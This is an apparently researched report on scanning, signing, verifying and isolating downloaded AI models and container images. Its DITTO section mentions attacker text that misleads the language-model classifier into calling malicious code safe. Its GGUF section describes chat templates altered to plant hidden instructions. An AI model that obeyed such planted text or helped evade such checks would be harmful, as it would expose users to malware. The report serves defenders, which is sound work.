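The results for the PickleBall set come from Kellas and colleagues, who assembled it, and Ali and Case, who tested more tools on it. The percentages for the DITTO set exclude models that a scanner failed to analyse. ModelScan failed on about a fifth of the models in that set.

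Picklescan missed anywhere from none to all of the malicious models, depending on the set. The PickleBall set consists mainly of malicious models that researchers had already found on Hugging Face, so scanner developers could have studied them. For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) designed models to get past the lists. These models contain the harmful commands but run them through a function from a package or extra file that the victim has to install or download first.

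That condition makes the 100% result less alarming, because someone who installs an attacker's Python package has already given the attacker a way to run code, with or without a malicious model. Pradhan and colleagues also found that only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked repositories for text generation contained a file listing packages to install. But their results show that a clean scan of a model is no reason to trust the packages its publisher tells people to install.

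Hugging Face's own version of Picklescan did better than the open-source version. It marked examples of two of the three ShadowPickle attacks as suspicious because they used functions it did not recognise. The third attack replaced a function on the list of permitted ones, and none of Hugging Face's five scanners flagged it.

What a scanner catches also depends on how people run it. Fickling missed 82 of the 84 malicious models in Ali and Case's test because it could not open PyTorch's archives. Pradhan and colleagues ran it through its Python interface, and it caught all 3,000 of their malicious models.

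### Examining how a model uses a function

Qin and colleagues designed DITTO to reduce false alarms. It uses the machine-learning library's own code to find the pickle, so it looks in the same place as a real loader. It then follows the pickle's instructions, but records calls to risky functions and their arguments instead of making those calls. It removes routine steps from the record and uses a language model to classify the rest as rebuilding a model or attacking the computer.

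For example, DITTO can detect that a YOLO model uses `getattr` only to fetch part of its own network. It caught all 92 malicious models in its test and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones. It took about four seconds per model, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

The comparison probably makes the older scanners look worse than they would on ordinary models. The set included 685 models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result and the 21 harmless models that it had labelled unsafe.

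DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, though these were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could put text in the file to make the language model classify the code as safe. This failed in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

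Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work on a large model hub, because real malware is rare. If 19 in a million models contain it, as Ali and Case's count suggests, a scanner that wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless models will produce about 7,000 false alarms for someone to examine for every 19 real discoveries.

Running several scanners together does not necessarily help. In Lan and colleagues' test, ModelAudit found all 70 groups of malicious files but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups. Adding ModelScan and Fickling neither improved detection nor removed any false alarms. The harmless files contained unusual objects that a cautious scanner might reasonably flag, so the false-alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary models.

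### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting builds the list of permitted functions into the loader. The list contains functions for rebuilding tensors and a few simple types of object. If a pickle refers to anything else, PyTorch stops with an error before making the call. The loader does this check itself, whereas a scanner has to predict how the loader will read a file.

PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13 in 2022 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. Version 2.6 also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious model run code even with `weights_only=True`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 18, 2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected. People using those versions need to update PyTorch because turning on the setting is not enough.

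The main drawback is that some harmless models do not load. Estimates of how many range widely:

- Pradhan and colleagues found that `weights_only` rejected 54 of 3,000 popular text-generation models, or 1.8%.
- Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function that was not on the list.
- In the PickleBall set, it rejected 38% of the harmless models.

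The last figure is high because Kellas and colleagues chose libraries that add their own object types to models. All 95 rejected models came from two versions of YOLO, the language library flair, and the audio library PyAnnote. `weights_only` loaded every harmless model from the other 12 libraries. The restriction will often affect people who work with YOLO, but users of ordinary language models will rarely notice it.

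Library developers often deal with this by turning the restriction off. The flair library does so for its own models, as does NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building AI models. When Liu and colleagues reported that NeMo could run code from a malicious PyTorch file, NVIDIA agreed that the problem was real but said it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". It put the issue aside for review a year later.

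Users may not know that a library has turned off the restriction, because they call the library's own loading command and never see the setting. They can check by searching the library's code for `weights_only=False`. PyTorch also lets users add individual functions to the list of allowed functions, which is safer than turning off the restriction, but they have to judge whether each function is safe.

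All successful ShadowPickle attacks on `weights_only` worked by replacing a permitted function on the victim's computer. PyTorch checked the function's name, found it on the permitted list and called the attacker's version. `weights_only` stopped 39 of the 1,000 models that used this method and all 2,000 that used the other two methods.

PickleBall, developed by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model needs, and permits only those. If a model refers to a function that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty stand-in and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains leftover training data.

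PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones, compared with 157 for `weights_only`, but it still rejected most of the YOLO models. Setting it up also takes some work. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before they could analyse it. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, but they knew of no such attack.

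### Converting a model to Safetensors

Converting a pickle model to Safetensors removes the need for a list, because a Safetensors file cannot call functions. A program loads the pickle, takes out the weights and saves them in the new format. The resulting file is safer to store and share than a pickle that has only passed a scan.

But the person who converts the model has to load the pickle once, which could run an attacker's code. They should load it with `weights_only` on or, if that fails, on an isolated machine with no passwords or private files. A user who downloads a converted copy from a stranger avoids this step but has to trust that the stranger did not change the weights.

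Conversion is also harder for the models that `weights_only` rejects, because they contain more than weights. The user needs trusted code from the library to rebuild the rest. Conversion does not remove a backdoor in the weights or a malicious instruction in the chat template.

Publishers often keep the pickle file after converting a model to Safetensors. In March 2025, people downloaded repositories with both formats about 1.7 billion times a month, according to Kellas and colleagues. A program that tries pickle first may still load the old copy, which users can prevent by deleting it or downloading only the Safetensors file. Some people who adapt a Safetensors model add a small pickle file with their training settings, and a small pickle file can carry an attack as well as a large one.

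New models seem to use pickle much less than older ones. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of all popular repositories in March 2025. The 44.9% figure includes many older models, so part of the difference comes from which repositories each study counted. Still, people who want a recent model can usually avoid pickle.

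For those who can't, the best choice is a current version of PyTorch with `weights_only` on. A scan is a useful extra check, but a clean result doesn't justify turning `weights_only` off.

### Watching what a model does

Ali and Case's ModelShield runs a model in a test environment and records requests to the operating system. It works out which requests came from the model and which from the surrounding software, then compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. For example, it raises an alarm if the model reads a login key, connects to an outside server and sends about as much data as it read, but not if the model only reads the key.

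This avoids the problem of function names, because a reverse shell has to open a connection whatever function the attacker uses. ModelShield caught all 29 published evasion methods that Ali and Case tried. Four of these used TensorFlow's own operations for reading files or sending data. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) reports that scanners that look for known signatures tend to miss such attacks. It recommends a conventional scan followed by an analysis of what the model's operations do together.

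ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless models in the PickleBall set, but it detected only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Many of those it missed were harmless demonstrations or had broken code. Nine others failed to run properly because they needed Windows or a missing Python package. When Ali and Case installed the packages, ModelShield caught five more.

Real malware can exploit the same weakness by waiting before it acts, running only on Windows, or first checking whether it is in a virtual machine. In Pradhan and colleagues' tests, ModelTracer, an earlier tool of this kind, missed some payloads that checked for a virtual machine.

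Ali and Case also compared ModelShield with other scanners on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face. ModelScan caught 29% of them, Picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison favours ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed.

Half of ModelShield's scans took no more than 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. That is fast enough for a model hub to scan new uploads, but the test machines have to be well isolated because they run any malicious code the models contain.

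### Checking GGUF files

Pickle scanners don't work on GGUF files, which contain no function calls. Recording requests to the operating system also helps little, because an altered chat template only adds text to a conversation. A checker made for GGUF files, such as gguf-radar, looks for different problems.

The most important part to check is the template. According to Fogel and colleagues, it is text in the file's metadata, usually named `tokenizer.chat_template`, and anyone can change it with ordinary editing tools. A checker can read it without loading the model.

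Searching the template for suspicious words would have found the PowerShell commands in the malicious models from November 2026. But like a list of forbidden functions, such a search misses anything not on the list, and an instruction to give wrong answers or recommend a certain website can consist entirely of ordinary words. Comparing the template with the original developer's and reading every difference works better. Some differences are harmless, because people who convert models to GGUF sometimes correct mistakes in the template.

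A checker can also calculate from the tensor table where the model's data should end. If the file is much longer than that, someone may have added a hidden program. This check is quick and does not depend on recognising the program, so compressing the program or putting filler after it would not help the attacker.

Finally, a checker can look for impossible sizes and positions that might exploit a bug in the loader. Loaders do some of this themselves. In tests for *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), the loader's own checks stopped every deliberately malformed GGUF file. But the tests covered only one setup, and llama.cpp has had several such bugs, so updating the loader is still necessary.

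Users need to check the exact file they are going to run, because an uploader can replace a clean template later, as Mir2k did.

### Scanning container images

A vulnerability scanner opens an image's layers, lists the software packages and their versions, and looks each one up in databases of known flaws. This tells the user which packages to update. But a new malicious program, such as the one in the altered Trivy images, has no entry in those databases. The scanner may not list the program at all, because scanners rely heavily on package managers' records, and an attacker can copy a program into an image without creating a record.

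Malware scanners compare the files in an image with known malicious programs. They can find a common cryptocurrency miner or a program from an earlier attack, but they may miss one that the attacker has just written or changed. They also can't examine code that isn't in the image yet, and a start command can download malware later, as the script in the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository did.

Before starting an image, users can run `docker image inspect` to see its start command, user account, environment variables and labels. An environment variable that makes programs load an extra library is worth investigating, as is a label that looks like an instruction to containerd, because a malicious image can use either to attack a host with outdated software.

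Running the image in a test environment and watching its network connections can reveal more. The altered KICS images sent their results to an unfamiliar server, which a tool for checking configuration files has little reason to do. But the tester has to give the program realistic work, including fake passwords to find, because some malware stays inactive until there is something to steal.

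## What do digests, signatures and provenance records prove?

A digest proves that two downloads contain the same bytes. A signature shows who approved those bytes, and a provenance attestation records who built them, from which source and how. None of these shows that the content is harmless. In May 2026, attackers published malicious packages with valid signatures and accurate provenance, because they had broken into the build process that produced both. The checks still stop many common attacks, but only if the user knows what result to expect and rejects any other result.

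### Pinning an image by digest

To pin an image is to request one exact version instead of whatever a tag currently points to. The attack on KICS in April 2026, when an attacker overwrote version tags on Docker Hub, is a good example of the difference. Suppose that three companies use the tool:

| | Requests the tag "v2.1.20" | Pinned the digest before the attack | Pinned the digest during the attack |
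|---|---|---|---|
| During the attack | Malware | Genuine image | Malware |
| After Docker restores the repository | Genuine image, unless a stored copy of the malware remains | Genuine image | An error from Docker Hub, or malware from a stored copy |

Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash can show that the bytes have not changed since you recorded it, but not that they were ever the right ones. A company that pinned an image by its hash during an attack is worse off than one that used the tag, because its settings still request the malicious image after everyone else has the genuine one.

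Malicious tags can also become available again after a takedown. In May 2026, attackers put malicious code in two GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps that projects use in automated builds. GitHub disabled both on May 19. *Docker Security Dispatch — Issue 7* (A'râbi, 2026) reports that they became available again on September 16 with the malicious tags still in place, and that about 15,000 repositories depended on one of the actions. A project that had pinned an earlier, clean commit would not have run the malicious code.

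### Pinning a model to a commit

On Hugging Face, a commit hash has the same role as an image digest. In the Transformers library, the user passes it as the `revision`, as Hugging Face explains:

```
from_pretrained("<account>/<model>", revision="<commit hash>")
```

Setting `revision` to "main" or "v1.0.0" does not give the same protection, because the repository's owner can move a branch or a tag. Bandit, a tool that looks for security mistakes in Python code, warns about both in its *B615* check.

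For example, the GGUF models that Mir2k uploaded in November 2026 contained malware from the first version. Someone who had pinned a commit from before November 26 would have avoided the altered chat template, but would still have had the malware hidden at the end of the file.

A commit also covers only one repository. In the Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found in 2026, a model's configuration could point to malicious code in a second repository, so pinning the model would not have pinned that code.

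### How Sigstore ties a signature to an identity

A publisher signs an artifact with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Traditionally, the publisher had to protect the private key for years, and a thief who copied it could sign malware until somebody noticed. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, replaces this long-lived key with one that the publisher uses once. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes the process:

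1. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub and receives a token that proves their identity. An automated build can do this too.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity and is valid for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the artifact and throws the private key away.
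4. A public log called Rekor records the signature, or a separate timestamp service records the time.
5. Whoever downloads the artifact later checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, and whether the signing took place within the ten minutes.

The log is designed so that nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. Rekor hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until there is a single hash for the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hash at each stage, and the user recalculates the final one. For a log with a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes.

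Anyone, including an attacker, can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature proves little until the user checks whose it is. The user has to know the expected signer in advance, for example that Checkmarx's own build process signs genuine KICS images.

If a rogue employee releases a model in the company's name, the log only makes the release visible, and somebody at the company still has to check the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in suggesting that the log would prevent such a release.

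### Flaws in the checking software

On December 3, 2026, Chainguard, which sells ready-made container images, disclosed a flaw that undermined the ten-minute limit. It involved Ed25519, a common type of signature. To check one, a program tests whether

```
S·B = R + h·A
```

where A is the public key, B is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, S and R are the two halves of the signature, and h is a number calculated partly from the signed message. Sigstore accepted a public key A that acts as zero on this curve. Then h·A is also zero, whatever the message is, and one signature fits every message.

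An attacker who stole a single login token could have obtained a certificate for such a key and used it to sign new artifacts indefinitely. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day. Programs that check signatures need the update.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Sigstore/Cosign/V3 package* (2026) reports that an attacker could get Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images, to accept a log entry for an unrelated artifact. The artifact being verified then appeared to be in the public log when it was not.

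Sigstore is easier to use than older signing tools, but many organisations still struggle to adopt it. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners, who described problems integrating Sigstore with existing systems, privacy concerns and obstacles within their organisations.

### Signed models

A model consists of many files, and an attacker might need to change only one of them, such as the chat template. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) therefore published a format in 2025 for signing all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists each of the model's files with its hash and includes a signature over the whole list. If someone alters a listed file, its hash no longer matches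 the list, and if they also change the list to match, the signature check fails.

Publishers can sign with Sigstore or with keys of their own. To check a Sigstore signature, the user runs a command like this:

```
model_signing verify <model folder> --signature <signature file>
    --identity <expected signer> --identity_provider <login service>
```

Several organisations have adopted the format to different degrees:

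- NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge.
- IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental.
- Google's model hub, Kaggle, tested a system that signs each model automatically during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account, as OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes.

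NVIDIA's announcement uses a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example of a signed model. NVIDIA's signature proves that NVIDIA released those files, but on its own it doesn't prove that they match Meta's.

Kaggle's system signs a model under the identity of the account that uploaded it. OpenSSF says users therefore no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account, but they still have to read the account name, because a fake account's models would be signed too. An attacker who took over a real account could also upload a model and get a genuine signature for it.

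### Why a signature rarely reaches the GGUF file

Many people who run models at home download a GGUF version made by a third party, which the developer's signature does not cover. The third party could sign the file, but this would only prove who made it, not that they rounded the original weights without changing anything else.

One way to check a converted file is to repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to reproduce the file exactly. The original weights and other input data were available for up to 148 of them, but none fully described the software setup used for the conversion, partly because the GGUF format has no place for this information.

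Two honest people can convert the same model and get files with different digests if their setups differ. The conversion program divides the weights into blocks and searches for the best scale for each block. Some processors can multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The small difference in rounding can change which scale the program chooses, and so change the stored numbers.

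Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They reproduced only one using the information on the models' pages. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and the exact precision of each tensor, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor. For most file types, turning off the combined multiply-and-add step made the results match across the machines they tested. The one model whose quality they measured lost almost none.

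They also looked at whether a user could accept small differences and search only for suspicious ones. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal variation, and their test did not detect a targeted change. A user who wants a GGUF file they can trace to its developer should download the signed original and convert it themselves.

### What provenance adds

A provenance attestation is a signed statement that names the source repository, the commit and the build process behind an artifact. It can reveal an attack even when the attacker has valid publisher credentials, as when it helped Docker recognise the malicious KICS images.

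Missing provenance can also indicate a malicious release. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, the company that develops the best-known YOLO models. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first malicious releases came through the project's own build process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen token, and these had no attestations. A user who required attestations would have rejected only the later releases.

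How much an attestation is worth depends on how hard it is to forge. SLSA, a standard whose name stands for "Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts", divides build systems into levels, which SLSA's *Build* defines as follows:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the publisher built the artifact | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
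| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from them | Prevents most tampering during the build |

### Malware with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, attackers showed why the difference between levels 2 and 3 matters. Their target was TanStack, a group of popular JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attack had three steps:

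1. The attacker proposed a change to the project. A badly configured automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own permissions.
2. That code put altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse.
3. The next release build loaded the altered files. They found the build's login token in memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

The attackers published 84 malicious package files this way, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The provenance records correctly listed TanStack's repository, branch and release process, so a user who checked all three would have found nothing wrong.

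The security company StepSecurity said the packages had valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA's maintainers disagree and say the service achieved only Level 2. They have an interest in defending their standard, but the rules support them because Level 3 explicitly prohibits one build from planting false entries in another's cache. Both sides agree on the main lesson, that provenance identifies the process that produced an artifact, "not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended", as StepSecurity put it in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

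Even Level 3 does not help if the source code is already malicious. SLSA now has separate rules for recording who wrote and reviewed each change. An independent organisation can also build the same source on its own machines. If the results differ, someone may have tampered with one of the builds. This works well for much ordinary software, and Liu and Tsai note that Debian, a version of Linux, can reproduce more than 96% of its packages exactly.

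### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a flaw in a component, when a company can search its SBOMs to find every image that contains that component.

A list for an AI system has to cover more. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends including seven groups of information: the list itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance. The entry for a model includes its producer, its licence, a hash of the weights or other model files, and the model it was developed from. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, a company could use these entries to find the fine-tuned versions it was running.

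But a bill of materials is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it. An attacker can leave malware off the list, and a signature proves only who signed the list.

Companies can also use these lists to enforce rules unrelated to malware. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) gives an example of a Kubernetes cluster that read a model's bill of materials and blocked the model because of its licence, even though it was properly signed.

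### How a company can block unapproved artifacts

Signatures do nothing unless something checks them and refuses artifacts that fail. A company can do this in two places.

The first is an internal registry, or mirror, which holds copies of approved images and models. The company blocks its machines from public registries and hubs, so the mirror is their only source. When an employee needs a new image, a reviewer or an automated system fetches it by digest, checks the publisher's signature and provenance, scans it, and adds the company's own signature. Some mirrors skip this review and automatically copy whatever employees request, including any malware.

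The second is an admission rule, which Kubernetes applies before it starts a container. In plain language, such a rule might say:

```
Start the container only if
    the image comes from the internal registry, and
    the request names a digest, and
    the company's approval system signed that digest, and
    the signature is in the log.
```

With this rule, an unapproved public image won't start, even if an employee requests it by mistake or an attacker puts it in the mirror.

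Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services*, built a working system of this kind with Kyverno, a program that enforces rules in Kubernetes. They argue that it stops someone who alters an image on its way to the cluster or uploads one without permission. But if an attacker steals an authorised signer's identity, a malicious image signed with it passes every check. The company then has to notice the unexpected entry in the log, so if it checks once an hour, the attacker may go undetected for up to an hour.

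Fotiou and colleagues suggest making the cluster wait for a set time before it accepts a newly signed image. A week would have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions of both KICS and Trivy. But urgent security fixes would also arrive a week late, unless someone could approve an exception.

An admission rule protects only the cluster. It does not cover images that a developer runs with `docker run` on a laptop, or models that a program downloads after its container has started. To cover models, the company has to store them in the mirror and verify their signatures before loading them.

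### Three attacks

This table compares how well the controls protect against a lookalike name, a stolen publishing credential and a compromised build system. It assumes the user checks for the right signer and source, not just a valid signature.

| Control | Lookalike name | Stolen publishing credential | Compromised build system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest or commit | No protection if the user pins the lookalike | Protects users who pinned a clean version earlier | Protects users who pinned a clean version earlier |
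| Signature | Stops it | Stops it if the stolen credential cannot also sign | Usually no protection, because the system signs the malware |
| Provenance | Stops it | Stops it if the attacker built the artifact elsewhere | Little protection at Level 2; Level 3 blocks many such attacks |
| Bill of materials | No protection | Helps to find affected copies afterwards | Helps to find affected copies afterwards |
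| Mirror with review and a waiting period | Gives a reviewer the chance to notice | Allows time for others to discover the attack | Allows time for others to discover the attack |

Signatures protect against lookalikes only if the person checking knows which signer to expect. Someone who believed that the account "Open-OSS" belonged to OpenAI would have accepted its signature on the fake Privacy Filter model. A company can avoid this by having one person look up the right identity and put it in a rule that applies to everyone.

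Publishers can make credentials harder to steal by letting their build system log in to the registry with a token that expires quickly, instead of a password that works for years. Nesbitt points out that the build process then becomes the credential, so anyone who takes control of it can publish. The Trivy images came through the publisher's build system, so checks on the signer and source might well have passed. An earlier pin or a waiting period would have been more useful in that case.

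### Images that Docker builds itself

Docker also recommends using its Hardened Images. It builds these from source on its own isolated systems and adds signed provenance, rather than republishing the original project's finished image. Someone who steals a project's Docker Hub password therefore cannot replace Docker's version. Docker argues in *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) that this makes attacks like the one on KICS much harder.

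Docker sells hardened images, so it benefits from this argument, but the reasoning is sound for attacks that use stolen passwords. The Trivy attack is weaker evidence for it. Docker reports that its own version of Trivy was unaffected, but also that its staff stopped automatic updates once they knew of the attack. This suggests that the build process alone might not have kept out a malicious release, because rebuilding malicious source code produces a malicious image.

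Hardened images also move the user's trust from many publishers to one company, Docker. This is probably an improvement for most users, because Docker can afford better security than a small project, but it makes Docker a more valuable target. Docker itself says that every registry and important publisher is at risk, "including Docker". Its catalogue covers only some of the images people need, and it does not help with models from strangers.

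According to A'râbi, Docker publishes the rules it applies to its hardened images, so people who don't buy these images can still test their own against the rules.

### Official guidance and what is binding

Most official advice on these controls is voluntary. Since 2017, the US standards agency NIST has recommended in its *Application Container Security Guide* that organisations keep a list of trusted images, verify their signatures and prevent any other images from running.

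The newer documents focus on bills of materials. In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and the other G7 countries' agencies published recommendations for AI systems, which they say are not mandatory. On July 29, CISA and 17 partner agencies, not including the UK's, updated their advice for all software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They added a hash and a licence for each component, and say the document creates no new requirements.

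The binding rules come mainly from the European Union. CISA notes that its Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. As adopted, this duty applies from December 2027. The Act covers products that companies supply commercially, so it will have little effect on anonymous uploads to a model hub.

The EU's AI Act also has documentation duties that overlap with the G7 recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes these duties as binding once they take effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

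## Which isolation limits the damage?

For most people, the best protection is a virtual machine that holds nothing valuable and shares almost nothing with the host computer. Ordinary containers depend on the host's kernel and on setup software that has had many flaws. But no form of isolation protects what the user deliberately gives to the program inside it. In September 2026, Docker disclosed two flaws that let code escape its virtual machines through folders users had shared with them.

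### What an attacker has to break

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Macs, sorts isolation methods by where the boundary lies. The same approach works for an unknown image or model:

| Where the artifact runs | What the attacker has to get past | What the attacker usually controls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, or the software that sets up the container | The whole host |
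| Container with a user namespace | The same | An account with few rights, unless the flaw is in the kernel or a privileged program |
| Docker in rootless mode | The same | The account that runs Docker |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, then the host's | The host |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor, or something the host shares with the machine | The account that runs the virtual machine, or the host |
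| Separate computer | Another computer on the network, or a person who copies files back | Only the separate computer |

A user namespace gives a container its own set of user IDs, so root inside the container can map to an account that owns nothing on the host. CNCF recommends user namespaces as a defense against the three runc flaws from 2025, because those attacks write to kernel files that only the host's root account can change. The Docker daemon still runs as root, so a flaw in the daemon can be serious.

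Rootless mode runs both the Docker daemon and its containers in a user namespace, under an ordinary account. Root in the container then usually maps to that account, so an attacker who escapes may not control the machine but can read the account's SSH keys and documents. Running rootless Docker under a separate account with no keys or private files is safer.

Both methods can work with GPUs, although NVIDIA's toolkit needs an extra setting in rootless mode. Neither should slow down calculations much, because the program still sends its requests directly to the host's kernel. This direct access is also their main weakness, as shown by Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that led Docker to block an encryption interface in May 2026. Docker called updating the kernel "the real fix".

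gVisor handles most of a program's requests in a kernel of its own, which runs as an ordinary process. Strict filters limit what that process can ask of the host. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, this stops attacks such as CVE-2024-21626, a runc escape from 2024. It did not stop CVE-2024-0132, because NVIDIA's toolkit ran outside the sandbox.

Kata Containers and Firecracker run the artifact in a virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who becomes root there still has to get out of the virtual machine. In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024, including CVE-2024-0132, and concluded that Edera's virtual machines would contain all of them. They work for Edera and argue mainly from the system's design. But their basic reason, that a flaw in the guest's kernel doesn't give the attacker control of the host's kernel, applies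 to other virtual machines too.

A separate computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's main one. It could be an old laptop or a rented cloud machine, as long as the user doesn't sign in to any accounts on it. It should be on a separate network, since an attacker could otherwise look for printers, file servers and other computers on the user's network.

### Using a GPU inside the boundary

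gVisor passes most GPU requests straight to NVIDIA's driver on the host. Most programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running calculations on its GPUs, work without changes, but only with certain driver versions. A flaw in a part of the driver that gVisor supports is still within the attacker's reach. The break-in at NHN Cloud, where attackers exploited flaws in NVIDIA's drivers, shows why this matters.

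Virtual machines normally use GPU passthrough, in which the host gives up the GPU and a driver inside the virtual machine controls it directly. An attacker who exploits that driver gains control of the virtual machine's kernel, not the host's, so passthrough is safer against driver flaws.

Using a GPU inside a virtual machine is also less convenient. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* says that all of a machine's GPUs must go to one virtual machine and that the host must not have NVIDIA's driver installed. The GPU that runs a workstation's screen is therefore usually unavailable to the virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's virtual machines for coding agents, has experimental GPU passthrough. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* limits it to Linux computers with x86 processors and a GPU that nothing else is using.

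According to Northflank's *GPU sandboxes*, most sandbox services cannot offer GPUs because they use Firecracker, which does not support passthrough. A proposed change to Firecracker adds basic support, but it is unclear whether any release includes it.

### How much speed it costs

Moore and Zenla compared several systems on one server without a GPU. The first column of results is the time each system took to start a container from an image already on the machine, and the second is its speed in a test that looks for prime numbers.

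| System | Start-up time | Processor test (events per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 seconds | 368 |
| gVisor | 0.68 seconds | 367 |
| Kata Containers | 1.91 seconds | 367 |
| Firecracker | 2.42 seconds | 184 |

The low Firecracker result probably comes from the software that connected it to containerd, which did not use all four processors well. Otherwise, calculations ran equally fast in every system tested. Programs that make many requests to the kernel slowed down more. Compiling Linux took at least 1.6 times as long in gVisor and Kata as in Docker, and a web-server test that took 15 milliseconds in Docker took 220 in gVisor.

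Running a language model is mostly calculation, so these delays matter less. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead to reading large files. A model may therefore take noticeably longer to load but generate answers at nearly its usual speed.

How much isolation slows GPU work depends on the task and the settings. The gVisor project describes its overhead as negligible, but its *nvproxy* change request reports that one host memory setting halved the speed of copying data from the GPU, from about 10.8 to 5.1 gigabytes per second, and proposes a fix.

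*MaLV-OS* (Bitchebe and Balmau, 2025) tested passthrough by training three types of model with one to eight V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA design. Training took 13% longer on average in a virtual machine, and 37% longer in the worst case, a model that needed a lot of image preparation on the main processor. Bitchebe and Balmau expect a larger difference with newer GPUs but did not test any. Trying out a downloaded model requires little image preparation, so the slowdown is probably smaller.

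Even a 37% delay would hardly matter for a first test of an unknown model. Inconvenience may be a bigger obstacle to isolation than the delay. *SideKernel* reports that most people who use coding agents run them without a sandbox, although it describes some of its evidence as anecdotal.

### What isolation cannot protect

An attacker doesn't have to break a boundary to use something the user has put on the other side of it. Docker says that its virtual machines keep an agent away from everything on the host "except what is explicitly shared". Docker's *Isolation layers* shows how much this exception can include:

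- **Project folders.** By default, the agent can change every file in the shared folder. It can add a Git hook, a script that runs on the host when the user next saves a version of the code. Git's usual list of changes does not show these scripts.
- **Hard links.** A file in the shared folder may be a second name for a file stored elsewhere. Changing one changes the other.
- **Login keys.** The virtual machine cannot copy the user's SSH keys, but by default it can ask the host to log in with them.
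- **The clipboard.** A program inside can put text on the host's clipboard, which the user might then paste into a terminal.

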